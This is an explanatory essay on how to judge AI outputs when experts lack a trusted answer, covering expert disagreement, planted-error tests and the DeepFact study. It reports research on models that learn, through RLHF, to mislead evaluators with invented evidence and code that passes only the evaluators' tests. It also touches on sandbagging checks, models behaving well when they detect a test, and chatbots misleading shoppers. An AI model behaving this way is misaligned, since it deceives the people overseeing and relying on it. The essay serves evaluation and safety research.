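# How to evaluate AI outputs when experts cannot establish the right answer

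## What it means to have no trusted answer

AI systems write proofs, research reports, clinical advice and forecasts, and people have to decide which of these to rely on. Usually they compare the output with an answer they already trust. For the hardest outputs nobody has such an answer, and sometimes the best experts in the field could not produce one. People or other AI systems then have to use their own judgement, and someone has to decide whether that judgement is any good.

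*Ground truth* is the fact or standard that makes an answer right or wrong, whether or not anyone knows it. A *reference label* is the answer that scorers treat as correct. The two can differ. Suppose two radiologists read a scan, both miss a small tumour, and both record "clear". The ground truth is that the patient has a tumour, but the reference label is "clear", so an AI system that finds the tumour is marked wrong. Tests of language models regularly run this risk. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) notes that test designers often get their reference labels, called "gold labels" in the field, by asking human raters for the correct response.

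An *evaluator* is a person or AI model that judges the quality of an output, and an AI model in that role is an *AI judge*. AI judges are used to test other models, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to have them also referee scientific papers, grade students, flag hate speech and assess job applications.

*Reliability* is how far repeated or separate judgements of the same output agree. *Validity* is how far a judgement tracks the quality it is meant to measure. An evaluator can be very reliable without being valid, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows with 2,160 recorded attempts by AI agents at benchmark tasks. When an AI judge assessed the same attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its errors were systematic, and their direction depended on the strength of the judging model and the information in its prompt. In one case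 about a cancellation, the benchmark's own scoring failed the agent, the AI judge passed it, and an evaluator built to examine when agents commit found that this one had committed too early. Running the AI judge again would not have helped to choose among these verdicts.

Developers rely on human judgement long before they release a system. In training on human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If raters make the same mistake often enough, the model can learn to repeat it. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, often carry human labels. People also use judgement when they decide whether to release a system or rely on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before release for the risk of catastrophic loss of control, a question with no answer key. According to METR's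 *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR's staff conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist raised their confidence that the results were not misleading.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that AI models' abilities in AI research are improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure. One of METR's tasks was to design a new AI evaluation. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

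### Four situations, and how to tell them apart

Sometimes an answer exists but nobody knows it, as with a mathematical conjecture that no one has proved or refuted. A computer can sometimes check a finished proof, but it cannot check a model's unproved claim that the conjecture is true. The winner of next year's election is also unknown, but an evaluator who can wait for the result can check a forecast against it.

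In other cases people know how to find the answer, but doing so would take too much time or money. For example, if a specialist needs twenty minutes to trace each claim in an AI research report, checking 400 claims takes more than 130 hours. Collecting human results to compare with a model's can take even longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

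Experts may also fully understand an output but disagree about its quality because they apply different standards. One doctor might mark down a chatbot for not sending a worried patient straight to hospital, while another might prefer that reply because needless emergency visits also do harm. Psychiatrists rating AI replies have disagreed in similar ways.

Sometimes several answers are right because the question itself is unclear. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A task is *ambiguous* if it gives too little information to identify a single interpretation. In their example, raters judge whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. A task is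 *vague* if it does not make clear where to draw the line. The abstract of *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives "stereotype" as an example. Raters can share a rough idea of what a stereotype is and still disagree about whether a mild generalisation counts as one.

Adding context to instructions can resolve ambiguity, but even a long rubric often leaves vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a rubric that OpenAI had an AI judge use to look for political bias in ChatGPT, including "asymmetric coverage". Most readers know what the phrase means, but someone still has to decide how lopsided an answer must be before it counts.

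To tell the situations apart, it helps to ask what would change if the experts had more evidence, a more precise question, or unlimited time to apply the methods they already have.

| Situation | Unlimited time | More evidence | A more precise question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Changes little | Can settle it: a proof, a measurement, the event itself | Changes little |
| Checking costs too much | Settles it | Changes little, since the evidence is already available | Changes little |
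| Experts hold different standards | Changes little | Changes little | Yields agreement on what each standard implies, but not on which to use |
| The question is ambiguous or vague | Changes little | Changes little | Settles it, or reveals several questions |

Different standards and unclear questions are the easiest cases to confuse. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a rating task "indeterminate" when either ambiguity or principled disagreement leaves more than one correct rating. Grouping the two is sensible for choosing a rating method that allows several right answers, but separating them is useful for deciding what to do next. Once the American and the Dutch rater hear each other's reading of the question, each can accept that the other answered correctly. Even after the two doctors explain their reasoning, each may still think the other is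 wrong about what good advice is.

A more precise question can also increase agreement among raters, and so reliability, without increasing validity. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline under which a comment is derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Raters following it should agree almost perfectly, but their labels will mislead if the list is badly compiled.

Evaluators can't give experts unlimited time, but they can run a small version of the test on a sample of disputed items. They can give some items more hours, some more evidence and some a rewritten question, and see which change moves the ratings. Real disputes often have more than one of these causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Much of the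 evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Better data would presumably help, and so might a tighter definition of "speeding up". Readers of the assessment also have to decide how far to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Goldman's novice

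Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, called that predicament the novice/2-expert problem. A novice must decide which of two people to believe when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. A scientist evaluating a colleague can start from her own opinions about the subject, but the novice has none, or none that he trusts, and no time to become an expert before deciding. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that might still justify a choice.

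A novice often can't judge the experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. But a novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman thought this evidence was easy to misread, since a well-coached witness can also sound quick and smooth. It is even less reliable with AI, because a language model can write a fluent case for either side.

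Agreement from other experts is the second source, and Goldman's treatment of it is the most useful part of the paper for anyone who plans to take a vote among evaluators. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' believing it. On learning that both believe $H$, the novice should multiply the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

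The left-hand fraction measures the evidence the novice gets from the first expert alone, and the right-hand fraction measures how much the second expert's agreement adds. If the second expert believes whatever the first believes, the numerator and denominator of the right-hand fraction are both 1, so the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the second expert follows the first only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether $H$ is true or false.

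Suppose each expert is four times as likely to believe $H$ when it is true as when it is false, and a novice starts at even odds. Learning that one expert believes $H$ raises the novice's confidence to 80%. A second expert who agrees raises it to 94% if the two are *conditionally independent*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one expert's mistakes give no information about the other's. Experts who merely copy the first leave it at 80%, however many there are. A partly independent expert still adds some confidence, but Goldman warned against assuming even partial independence, since people in one field often learned from the same third person. A small group of reliable and independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger one.

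Ratings and credentials, his third source, share this weakness. Established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and basic facts that they themselves accept, so a diploma is partly another endorsement from people who hold the same views.

Outsiders can often discover interests and biases more easily. Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to see from outside.

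Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. He argued that novices can check a record without being able to work out the answers themselves, because an answer can be out of reach at one time and plain to everybody later. Ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to tell. If an expert keeps being right about such things, the novice can conclude that the expert has some special knowledge, even without sharing it. Experts who pass this test can then vouch for others.

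Goldman called his conclusion mixed. A juror, for instance, cannot collect the track records of rival witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about this whole line of work and doubts that it reliably takes people from uncertainty to a better justified judgement.

Someone choosing between a panel of doctors and an AI judge is in the novice's position, and can apply Goldman's list by finding out how each did on past questions that have since been settled, whether the panel members reached their verdicts separately, and who pays them. Three AI judges trained on much the same data may be more like a guru's followers, who repeat one opinion, than like three independent witnesses. Goldman defined an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to reach more. But where experts disagree over standards, no later event,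 such as an eclipse, will show who was right, so there is no track record to check.

### The experimenter's regress

Track records work when the right answers eventually become known. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied a case in which scientists disagreed about whether they had. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar, which should vibrate when the waves pass through it. He reported about seven peaks a day, far more than theories of the universe could easily accommodate. Six other groups looked and found nothing. Weber criticised all six experiments. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's notes on Collins's chapter about the episode, records that Weber's critics also found fault with five of them.

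Collins called this difficulty the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, but to learn whether a detector is good, they must see whether it gives the correct result, which depends on whether the waves are there. Collins (2018) later argued in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that the regress arises because experiments depend on know-how that nobody can write down in full, so the result is the only reliable sign that someone did the work properly. The scientists he interviewed in the 1970s fell back on other signs, including the prestige of a colleague's university, past failures and even nationality. Feiten fairly objects that scientists' use of such criteria does not prove that no scientific ones existed.

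Without a trusted answer, researchers can still calibrate a detector by sending it a pulse of known size and checking whether it registers, but this assumes that the pulse acts on the bar much as a gravitational wave would. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors this way and found them at least as sensitive as his. One researcher objected that a push at one end of the bar is not the same as a wave passing through all of it. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration.

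Allan Franklin, a philosopher of science, thinks the physicists nevertheless had good reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out. The critics swapped data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and still found nothing. Weber's analysis could not pick up the calibration pulses, a programming error had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had once reported coincidences in data recorded four hours apart. No single point formally proved incompetence, but together they make a strong case. Collins denies that he ever called the critics irrational. He holds that data alone do not force a conclusion while scientists are still willing to argue.

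Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, adds that the gravitational-wave episode is not at all typical of physics. But evaluating AI outputs on open questions resembles that episode. The evaluator plays the role of the detector, and people would like to confirm that it is good by seeing it give correct verdicts on the same outputs whose correctness is in dispute.

Franklin's list suggests what evaluators can do in the meantime. They can exchange their reasoning as well as their verdicts, try a rival's method on their own material and look for plain mistakes. They can also be tested on hidden cases. Gravitational-wave researchers later tested themselves this way, secretly inserting fake signals into their detectors for colleagues to find. The AI equivalent is to mix outputs with known errors in among the real ones. Like the use of Weber's pulses, this assumes that the planted cases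 are enough like the real ones. An evaluator that catches planted errors in textbook proofs may still miss a subtle gap in a new kind of argument, and a critic can dispute how similar the two tasks are.

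## Why experts misjudge difficult AI outputs

An expert who misses a gap like that may be competent and careful. Much of the difficulty comes from how AI systems produce their outputs and how people choose which ones the expert sees.

### Checking costs more than producing

A mathematician can reject a proof after finding one step that fails, but has to be satisfied with every step before accepting it, and nothing shows when they have checked enough. A language model can write another proof while they are still checking the first.

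Much of the difficulty in judging a hard AI output is in finding the errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI model chosen for being fairly weak, so that it would face problems beyond its reach, as an expert might. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems, and 0.90 when it only had to decide whether one particular suspected error was real and serious. An expert reviewing a long and unfamiliar argument usually has to find the suspect line without help.

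*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source language models, notes that such models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper written with them can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. Nie and colleagues ran their error-finding software on eleven OpenAI preprints, and in each one it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Experts also have more to read. According to *K2-Horizon*, the preprint server arXiv received 284,486 new papers in 2025, 53% more than in 2022. From January to September 2026, it received 30% more than in the same months of 2025.

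Peer reviewers missed most errors even before they had AI outputs to review. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't make its output easier to check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they did it at least some of the time. One way to check is to compare the answer with other sources online. That works for a restaurant's opening hours but not for a new theorem, because no other source has it yet.

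### Fluency, confidence and length

Reviewers who can't check everything in a piece may judge it by how well it reads. This works fairly well for human authors, because people who write clearly and precisely about a technical subject have usually spent time on it. But language models write fluently whether or not the content is sound. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the same problem with code that runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm, and with polished figures that misrepresent the data.

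An AI's confidence is no better as a guide to whether its answer is right. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes a mathematical collaboration in which the AI gave an incorrect formula with complete confidence, then confirmed it when the researchers asked it to check. Training can make such habits worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists long answers, overconfidence and agreement with the user among the biases that may arise when developers train a model on an imperfect measure of human preference.

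People can misjudge which AI assistant to trust when they don't learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of their answers with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Some participants got an assistant that always argued for the correct answer, and others got one that always argued for a wrong answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Experts would bring more knowledge to the conversation than these participants did, but an expert judging an open problem also doesn't learn the right answer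 afterwards.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas written by either experts or a language model, and expert reviewers scored the ideas before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas' score for expected effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13 once the research was done, while the human ideas' score barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The final gap was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' steeper fall was. The reviewers had apparently overrated the AI ideas before they could see results.

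### Mistakes that do not look human

Reviewers learn where to look for errors by reading other people's work. Someone marking a student's proof expects mistakes in the hardest calculation and takes a slip in the easy part as a sign of carelessness elsewhere. Early versions of ChatGPT didn't fit this pattern, because they could handle complicated symbolic work and then fail at simple arithmetic. Newer models seldom fail so visibly, so reviewers get less warning that errors may appear where they don't expect them.

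Reviewers are unlikely to look for errors that a human would be unlikely to make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such errors "alien mistakes". It gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the file name and behave well because of it. Anyone could fix the name in seconds, but a reviewer would be unlikely to check it. The idea is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples and does not measure how often reviewers miss alien mistakes compared with ordinary ones.

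### What selection for approval leaves behind

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a set of AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, places where he had deleted information from a paper. Correcting the other 93 would greatly improve the papers, but the same reviewers might then find nothing wrong even though all seven omissions remained.

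The danger is greater when a developer trains a system to win approval, or picks the outputs that win it, and the share of correct outputs doesn't rise much. Take an expert who accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. The second figure is the expert's *false acceptance rate*. If $p$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct outputs that the expert accepts and $f$ the false acceptance rate, then

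$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

On a hard task, perhaps one output in ten is correct. The table follows 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct and 900 wrong.

| | Expert accepts 20% of wrong outputs | Expert accepts 40% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 180 | 360 |
| Chance that an accepted output is correct | about 35% | about 21% |
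| Accepted outputs per correct one | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Even in the better case, most of what the expert accepts is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls the wrong share of accepted answers "false trust", which is 65% in the better case and 79% in the worse one. Rejecting every output unread would give 900 correct verdicts out of 1,000, more than the expert's 815 in the better case. This is one reason Nie and colleagues advise against judging evaluators by accuracy when correct answers are rare. For an accepted output to have a 90% chance of being correct, the false acceptance rate would have to fall to about 1.2%.

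An expert's false acceptance rate can double even if the expert gets no worse at catching any kind of flaw. Suppose wrong outputs have either familiar flaws, which the expert misses 5% of the time, or unfamiliar ones, which the expert misses 65% of the time. If a quarter of wrong outputs have unfamiliar flaws, the expert accepts 20% of wrong outputs overall. Training against the expert's verdicts mostly removes the familiar flaws, because those are the ones that usually get penalized. Once 58% of the remaining wrong outputs have unfamiliar flaws, the expert accepts about 40% of them overall.

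Repeated attempts can also fool an expert. Suppose a system can't solve a problem at all but submits ten different attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of fooling the expert. The chance that at least one fools the expert is 89%.

Training on human approval can still be useful. If the same training raised the share of correct outputs from 10% to 18%, that increase would cancel the doubling of the false acceptance rate, and accepted outputs would be as trustworthy as before. So it matters whether the training improves correctness or only persuasiveness.

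### The 2024 experiment on misleading evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on human ratings described earlier. They compared people's judgements of outputs from two small models, one for reading-comprehension questions and one for programming, before and after the models had this training.

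The evaluators for the reading task were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per item to read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and judge the model's answer to a two-choice question, which came with an argument for that answer. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

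The training rewards approximated human approval. For reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. One was trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site, the other on people's judgements on the reading task itself. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a couple of simple tests and stopped.

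| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness, but evaluators approved more of their outputs. Under the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than coin tosses. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

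On reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer switched to arguing for the other answer halfway through. On programming problems, it wrote tangled code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, though that model's programs often failed the evaluator's first test. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less.

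These evaluators were not leading experts, and nobody can read 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes. Before the training began, their error rates on reading questions were already above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment is best read as a study of competent people in a hurry, and Wen and colleagues did not test how more capable evaluators would do.

A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reran part of the reading experiment and found that the model answered "B" 88.5% of the time even before the feedback training. The code had cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The reward models were not given the story. A model trained this way can hardly earn its reward by being right, so it has to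 earn it by sounding right. When the researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller repairs, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Their rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. When the critics restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The cuts alone therefore can't explain the original result. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems, though the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if that accounted for most of the effect there. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, the original team argued that many companies truncate text in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated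 people who lack the time to read it.

The critique of the training does not change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But it does cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces such models, and the experiment's numbers do not reliably predict what a well-run laboratory would get.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in online shopping advice. They trained two chatbots on ratings from an AI judge, which rated the first straight after the conversation and the second after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 people tried the chatbots. Users rated the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs, and 64% of buyers regretted their purchase. For the second chatbot, the ratings were 3.69 and 3.71, and 23% of buyers regretted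 their purchase. The shoppers could only see the product details by asking the chatbot, which makes them easier to mislead than a reviewer with the full text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they dispute how strongly the effect shows up when developers train on the ratings of paid evaluators.

### Research that nobody can easily mark

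Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to having AI agents do much of the research on keeping later AI systems safe, a plan that many AI researchers take seriously. At the end of the process, someone must estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents do not sabotage the work, this estimate could be badly wrong and everyone involved could believe it.

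Their argument is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Both parts of the definition matter. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, since nobody can write down exact criteria for it, but people do it very well. Deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour outside the laboratory is also fuzzy, and people have no good record at it.

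Collecting more ratings averages out reviewers' random mistakes but not their systematic ones. A system trained on those ratings learns to make the errors that people tend to approve. When people with the same tendencies then review its work, they are least likely to catch those errors.

Experts can also become overconfident when they combine results that share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, and someone who started at even odds ends up 99.9% sure. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers would look reassuring even for an unsafe model. Then no number of papers can multiply the odds by more than five, and the same person should be at most 83% sure. Every paper may still be correct given its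 assumptions. One reader of the *Automated alignment is harder than you think* forum summary compared this to the credit models used before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their correlations from a period when house prices had only risen.

AI agents can have even more in common than Goldman's experts who learned from the same person, because they may have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that their nine votes gave about as much information as two independent votes.

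Bowkis and colleagues concede two points that, taken alone, weaken the argument: many of the errors current systems make are still fairly easy to catch, and science has done well despite poor individual judgement. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, in the nineteenth century, but gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Later work exposes what reviewers miss, at least in fields like physics where people can test ideas easily, but this has worked less well in psychology.

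The dispute over the 2024 experiment is a small example. The truncated stories did not stop reviewers from accepting the paper for a major conference. Other researchers found the problem when they tried to build on the code and wondered why the model kept answering "B". This took time, and other papers cited the result in the meantime, but the mistake was easy to correct and nobody was hurt.

That kind of repair works only if people notice the error while they can still act on it. A mathematician who uses a false lemma will probably run into problems. But people who wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe may discover the mistake only when someone deploys it, and if it then causes a catastrophe, there may be no second attempt. Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on this difference, so it gives little reason to despair of AI-written research in fields where failures are visible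 and survivable. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar division in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and he worries more about the rest.

Another reader of the forum summary thought that the paper exaggerated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people know AI-written research contains errors and will trust it less, so millions of AI papers might move opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. The main loss would then be wasted effort. This seems partly right, and it may describe most fields. But people need to know how much to discount the research. In the worked example, someone who believes that 35% of accepted outputs are correct is badly overconfident once the false acceptance rate has doubled. The expert's verdicts alone would not reveal the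 change, because the expert would accept more outputs, which would also happen if the system had improved.

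## Testing evaluators with questions whose answers are known

Testers can tell whether an expert has started accepting more wrong outputs only if they know which outputs are wrong. On a hard task nobody knows this about the real outputs, so testers can add *planted items*, which are test cases with known answers hidden among the items an evaluator judges. If evaluators can't tell the planted items from the rest, their mistakes on them give some idea of how often they misjudge similar real items.

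### Running the test

Testers usually make a wrong item by damaging an output that people have already checked. They might change a number, swap two citations or delete a step in an argument. Someone then has to confirm that the change made the output wrong. In *EduPanel*, a study of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 34 false ratings and had to discard eight that did not make fair test items.

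Testers also need correct items. Incorrect items alone let them estimate the false acceptance rate but not the *false rejection rate*, which is the share of correct outputs that an evaluator rejects. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 found 12 of 44 flaws in a set of dental exam questions. Every question in the set had a flaw, so the study couldn't measure how often GPT-4 would object to a sound one.

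An evaluator can raise so many false alarms that its good detection rate is meaningless. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into AI-written medical answers and had an AI judge look for each type. The judge reported one type, failure to ask the patient for more information, in about 45% of 500 unaltered answers. Some of those answers may really have had that fault, so testers also have to check the items they treat as correct.

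Suppose testers hide 20 planted errors in an expert's workload and the expert catches 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, and the estimated false acceptance rate is 40%. With so few items, both could be far off. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of items, the Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

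where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it gives a detection rate between roughly 39% and 78%, so the false acceptance rate could be anything from 22% to 61%. In the earlier example, where one output in ten was correct and the expert accepted 95% of the correct ones, the chance that an accepted output is correct would then lie between about 15% and 32%. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% caught, the interval for the detection rate narrows to between 53% and 67%.

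An evaluator with a perfect score on 20 items could still have a false acceptance rate of about 14%. In the earlier example, accepted outputs were 90% trustworthy only if the rate was about 1.2%, and the expert would have to catch around 250 planted errors in a row to show that. A short test can therefore show that an evaluator is poor, but not that one is excellent. These calculations also treat the items as independent, but ten errors of the same kind in one paper give less information than ten different errors in ten papers.

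Testers can use the two error rates to decide how far to rely on each kind of verdict. Suppose the expert who catches 60% of errors also wrongly rejects 10% of correct items. When this expert accepts an output, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. When the expert rejects one, the odds that it is wrong rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or 6. Testers could reasonably act on this expert's rejections and send the acceptances to someone else for a second check.

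### The DeepFact study

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists who checked the claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists were PhD students, because senior researchers in the pilot had often paid less attention to fine detail. Each needed a first-author paper and reviewing experience in their field. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

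Each expert wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three AI systems produced reports on the questions, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The test set has 15 of these reports, which implies five experts. The experts knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The researchers picked about 40 sentences per report, favouring those central to its argument or that an AI checker had doubted. Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were planted, 120 of them false and 23 true. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports, following a list of mistakes that AI systems had made in the pilot. In one sentence they swapped the two papers credited with two findings. In another, they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. In a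 third, they changed perseverance from one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores to the main one. Altering real sentences saved a lot of work, since the researchers only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. The true items were narrow claims with a citation, which an AI model and then a person had checked against the cited source.

Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the planted items correctly, or 87 of 143, although they had reported high confidence in their answers.

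Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score. It starts with the experts' labels and their written reasons. An AI verifier checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with a label, it must submit its own verdict with evidence. The expert compares this with the reasons for the existing label and decides whether to change the label. The researchers score the verifier only after this review, using the revised labels, so it gets credit for correcting an expert.

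After a first round working alone, which took about two thirds of their total time, the experts did this in three more rounds, each with a stronger verifier. The researchers warned them that both the AI's verdicts and their own contained mistakes, but did not tell them how good each verifier was. Accuracy on the planted items rose to about 80%, then 85%, then 90.9% over these three rounds. The paper refers to "four rounds" because it includes the first.

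### How much the experts improved

An expert who rejected all 143 planted items would have been right 84% of the time, because 120 of them were false. The experts labelled each item "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory", and the 84% assumes that either of the last two counted as correct for a false item. Huang and colleagues merge those two labels when they score AI verifiers, but they state this only for the verifiers, so it may not apply to the experts. If the experts had to give the exact label, rejecting everything would have scored lower, and some of their mistakes may have been confusions between "inconclusive" and "contradictory".

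If any rejection counted, the unaided experts scored 23 points below what they would have scored by rejecting everything, and only 7 points above it after three audits. Rejecting everything would still have been a very poor way to do the real work, because only 27% of the claims, excluding the planted errors, have a final label of unsupported.

The overall accuracy also doesn't show how often the experts accepted false claims or how often they rejected true ones. The unaided experts gave 87 correct answers. They could have accepted all 23 true claims and caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or rejected every true claim and caught 87 false ones, so their detection rate was between 53% and 73%. After the last audit, 13 answers were still wrong. If all 13 were on true claims, the experts wrongly rejected more than half of the true claims. One remedy is to average the share of false claims caught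 and the share of true claims accepted, so that rejecting everything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

It is also hard to tell how much the AI's evidence helped, since the experts might have corrected some mistakes just by looking again. The first audit's results, converted here from percentages into numbers of planted items, give some indication.

| Expert alone | AI verifier | Expert after the audit | Items |
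|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
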